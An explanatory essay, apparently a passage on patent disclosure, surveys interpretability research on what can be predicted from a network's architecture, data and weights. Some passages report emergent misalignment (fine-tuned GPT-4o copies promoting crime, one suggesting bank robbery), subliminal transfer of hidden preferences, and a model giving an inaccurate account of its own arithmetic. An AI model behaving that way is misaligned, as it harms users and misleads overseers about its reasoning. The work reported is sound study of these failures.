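An architecture shows what a network takes in and what it cannot do. For example, a heart detector cannot compare the intervals between beats if its input recording is too short. Within such limits, the architecture leaves much of what the network learns undetermined, even when the task is simple arithmetic.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. It had learned to place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, and to add them by adding their angles.

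On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them by multiplication:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = sin 300° × cos 90° + cos 300° × sin 90° = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, or 1 o'clock.

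Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and found that networks with a similar layout often learn a different method, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The average for 6 and 7 is at 195°, which doubles to 390°, the same angle as 30°, and also gives 1.

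The average of 6 and 7, which are neighbours, is 0.97 from the centre of the circle, while the average of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. A Pizza network's score for the right answer shrinks with this distance, but a Clock network's does not. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to the centre itself, so 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers. Clock networks did not fail at particular differences.

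Both kinds of network answer every sum correctly when they use all their circles, so test scores cannot distinguish them, but the architecture provides a clue. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each input influences the processing of the others and can do the multiplication that the Clock needs. When Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched after less weakening. A reader who knew the attention strength and width could therefore often guess which of the two methods a network used. But only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and in deeper networks the share with circles was between 6% and 12%.

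How much these differences matter depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 4 is the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. Theory can also predict some of what a small network will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circles emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. But a reader who knows only the general method cannot tell which sums a damaged or simplified copy will get wrong. Nobody has a comparable theory for a heart detector.

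### Known training, unexpected behaviour

A network learns its behaviour from training data, but knowing exactly what the data contain may not be enough to predict that behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code, as one might expect, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

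Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They asked the copies 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Copies trained on wrong answers often promoted crime or harm, and copies trained on correct answers did not. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of this behaviour on average than obviously wrong ones, which few people reading the data would have guessed.

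*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested. Each family also had a control model trained the same way on secure code.

All these models would still satisfy a claim to "a language model that writes Python code". A specification with the 6,000 examples and the recipe would teach the claimed invention without preparing the reader for the model's other behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If a company used such a step but did not disclose it, a reader who followed the rest of the recipe would get a model with the same skill but very different behaviour.

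### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder still to foresee from the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
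3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names cats, although its training data consists only of numbers. A patent specification that described only the content of the data would omit the information that matters, which is where the numbers came from.

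The training method matters just as much. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on the same 25,800 lists with ordinary fine-tuning and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is a million numbers for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix (table) of weights. LoRA keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. The smallest correction, of rank 1, uses 2,000 numbers for a matrix of that size. The student named cats 3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% of the time after rank-1 LoRA.

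Nief and colleagues concluded that the transfer of a hidden preference was strongest at middle ranks and was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. Ordinary fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but needed far more data. Feng and colleagues suspect that any restriction on how freely the weights can change favours simple solutions, and that the hidden preference is part of a simple solution. If they are right, an engineer who chose a small correction as the cautious option would strengthen the side effect.

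The outcome can depend even on the opening instructions to the student. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, which used wolves instead of cats, the training examples began by telling the student that it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test question began the same way, but in 0.9% when the question began by telling it that it was Qwen, another company's model.

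The effect usually depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. A preference for an animal transferred, but a more complex opinion, such as "AI is superior to humans", did not. But the effect can also extend to a different kind of input. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers also came to represent pictures as closer to the teacher's theme, such as an animal or a colour. This happened even when the teacher was instructed to hate the theme.

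The heart company would run a similar risk if it used an earlier detector to label its recordings and then trained a new detector on those labels, starting from the same network as the earlier one. The new detector could pick up quirks of the earlier one through labels that look ordinary. Nobody has shown this for heart recordings, but the company could easily state in its specification how it obtained the labels.

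### When the data do predict the behaviour

Training data are usually a good guide to what a network will learn, which is why these results are striking. A network trained on 200,000 labelled heart recordings learns to detect atrial fibrillation, and no one would expect it to learn an unrelated skill such as translation. Emergent misalignment has also become more predictable since its discovery. Wang and colleagues produced it by training on wrong advice in every subject they tried, so an engineer who sees such a dataset now knows to test for it.

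*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in most cases, a model fine-tuned on narrow material became more broadly misaligned as its training loss fell. Changing the learning schedule made little difference. The original model's internal activity, before any fine-tuning, partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores between questions.

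That is better than guesswork, but the researchers needed the starting model's weights to obtain the internal activity, so a written description of the data would not have been enough. It is also hard to predict what a model will learn from human-written data. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from such data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers from a public forum and found misalignment even after training on the answers that readers had rated highest, although the lowest-rated ones caused more. Someone reading a specification that described the training data as "highly rated expert answers" would probably have expected a well-behaved model.

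### What researchers can find in the weights

A reader who has a network's weights can run experiments that would be impossible with a written description alone. The main tool is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring what changes. Most experiments also use activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as it processes a particular input.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the adding network by ablation. When they removed the five key circles they had identified, the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything else, about 95% of the possible circles, it did slightly better than the intact network. A formula based on the five circles reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Few explanations of trained networks are as complete, and this one covers a network that does a single kind of sum.

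In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a much larger network, the company's own commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using a method called circuit tracing, they built a replacement model with 30 million "features" in place of the original's units. Each feature is active only rarely, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given question, the researchers could then graph which features influence which others on the way to the answer.

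When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Because the graph described the replacement model, they checked it by intervening in the real one. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the real model answered "Sacramento", so the state was a step in its calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful examples they published capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. The article also describes a model that added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and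 working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Quoting a model's description of its own method in a patent specification would therefore prove very little about how the model works.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. One needed only nine connections to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation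 mark.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence is that they correctly predicted an error from a circuit they had found. A Python list can contain other lists, and the model has to close the right number of brackets. The circuit detected opening brackets and then averaged that signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models.

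### The strongest results of 2026

Later work has examined individual weights more closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike in ordinary models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to split an ordinary model's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For any given input, the method looks for the fewest components needed, and a researcher should be able to remove the others in any combination without changing the output. This test is demanding because many explanations hold only when the researcher removes everything else at once.

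The 2026 result most relevant to disclosure concerns a model's behaviour rather than its mechanism. Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models. One model turns a network's activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Anthropic scores the pair on how close the rebuilt activations come to the originals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Access to the weights can therefore sometimes make up for undisclosed data, at least when somebody is looking for a planted fault.

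Researchers still disagree about how far interpretability research will go. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that networks are easier to understand than they look. One unit in an image network had seemed to respond to both cars and cats, but Cammarata concluded that it responds to a V shape common to both. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at fully understanding networks' mechanisms and now concentrates on monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A patent office could hardly demand a full explanation from applicants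 when a team with complete access to its company's models has set that goal aside for now.

Most of these methods require a network that runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) instead studies a language model that sees only a written copy of the weights. A patent reader given the weights in a printed annex would be in much the same position until someone typed them into a computer. Outsiders can already run and study published networks with the tools released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

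### Several explanations that fit one network

Even a reader who has the weights and finds an explanation that passes every test may not have found the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to compute it, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". These two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. If both inputs are 1, "a or b" and "a and b" are both 1, while "a and not b" and "b and not a" are both 0.

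The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could list every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the whole task perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving some 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started from two candidate formulas and searched for places in the network that behaved accordingly. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units, no network had exactly one explanation, and the median number from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000.

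These networks are very small, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But greater size alone probably does not narrow the explanations to one, since the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

This would complicate a lawsuit over a claim to a network that "compares the intervals between heartbeats". The company's expert might produce a circuit in the rival's network that compares these intervals and perfectly reproduces the network's diagnoses, while the rival's expert might produce an equally accurate circuit that doesn't compare them.

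Méloux and colleagues consider the practical view that, for readers who want to use the network, several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict its behaviour or change it in a controlled way. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit meets that standard, even if another description would too.

### What each item reveals

The table compares what a reader could predict and explain from each kind of disclosure.

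| Disclosed item | What a reader could predict | What a reader could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture alone | Input format, computing cost and some things the network cannot do | Why it cannot do them; rarely how it does the task |
| Training data alone | The task it will probably learn, and some weak spots, such as missing types of patient | Why a familiar kind of error is likely; little about side effects |
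| Architecture, data and full recipe | Average performance, and behaviour on new inputs after retraining and testing | Which data or settings cause a behaviour, by changing them and retraining |
| Weights with running code | The output for any input, by running it | Parts of the calculation, through experiments on the network |
| Weights before and after fine-tuning | The same, for both versions | What the fine-tuning changed |

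The last row is based on Wang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o's internal features before and after the harmful training. One feature that became more active corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. In some cases, the feature's activity revealed a problem before the researchers' ordinary questions did. An applicant who adapts a published network should therefore identify the exact starting version, so that readers can make the same comparison.

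### Disclosures that would add understanding

Besides a network's architecture, data and weights, a company could report what it has learned about the network's behaviour. Patent law does not generally require such reporting, but some of these findings take little time or effort to check.

The simplest tests use unfamiliar inputs. Premature heartbeats make the rhythm irregular in people who do not have atrial fibrillation. Suppose the company runs its detector on 1,000 such recordings and it wrongly diagnoses atrial fibrillation in 300. A cardiologist learns more from that figure than from the 95%, because it suggests that the network relies heavily on irregular intervals. Anyone with the weights and the recordings can repeat the test. If the company claims a training recipe, it should report the range of results from networks trained with several different seeds.

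Choosing the tests is difficult because standard questions can miss a problem that appears when the context resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the same questions were put in a coding template. The heart company should therefore test its model on new patients, using both the hospital machines from training and new ones, and it could let someone outside the company choose some of the tests. Even then, testers would be unlikely to ask about subjects that seem unrelated to the training data, such as cats when a model was trained on lists of numbers.

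Ablations show what a result depends on. The company could remove the small wave before each heartbeat from all 10,000 test recordings, half of which show atrial fibrillation. If accuracy stays near 95%, the network hardly uses the wave. If the network depends on it entirely, it will diagnose atrial fibrillation in everyone, and accuracy will fall to 50%. Readers with the weights can rerun this test in minutes. The company could also retrain the network without part of the data, and readers with the data and the recipe can check the result. Ablation results need some caution, because a network may fail on an edited recording only because it looks unlike anything the network has processed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own ablations.

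A verified explanation requires more of the company, because it has to predict the network's behaviour. Suppose the company believes that its network averages the irregularity over the whole recording, as the bracket circuit did with brackets. The network should then miss short episodes in long recordings. The company could take 500 new recordings and, before running the network, write down which ones it expects the network to get wrong. If the network gets 25 wrong, recordings picked at random would be errors about 5% of the time. If the company names 30 recordings and 18 of them are errors, its predictions are right 60% of the time and include 18 of the 25 errors.

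An examiner or a competitor could repeat the exercise with other recordings and check whether a simpler rule, such as "expect errors on noisy recordings", does equally well. If it does, the explanation adds nothing. If the predictions hold up, readers know when to distrust the detector, even if Méloux and colleagues could find another account of its weights that fits just as well. Interpreting each circuit by hand took Gao and colleagues about a day of one researcher's time, and those circuits came from small models doing simple tasks. A company with a 5-million-weight detector could perhaps do something similar for its main behaviour. For a large language model, it is more realistic to ask for tests on unfamiliar inputs.
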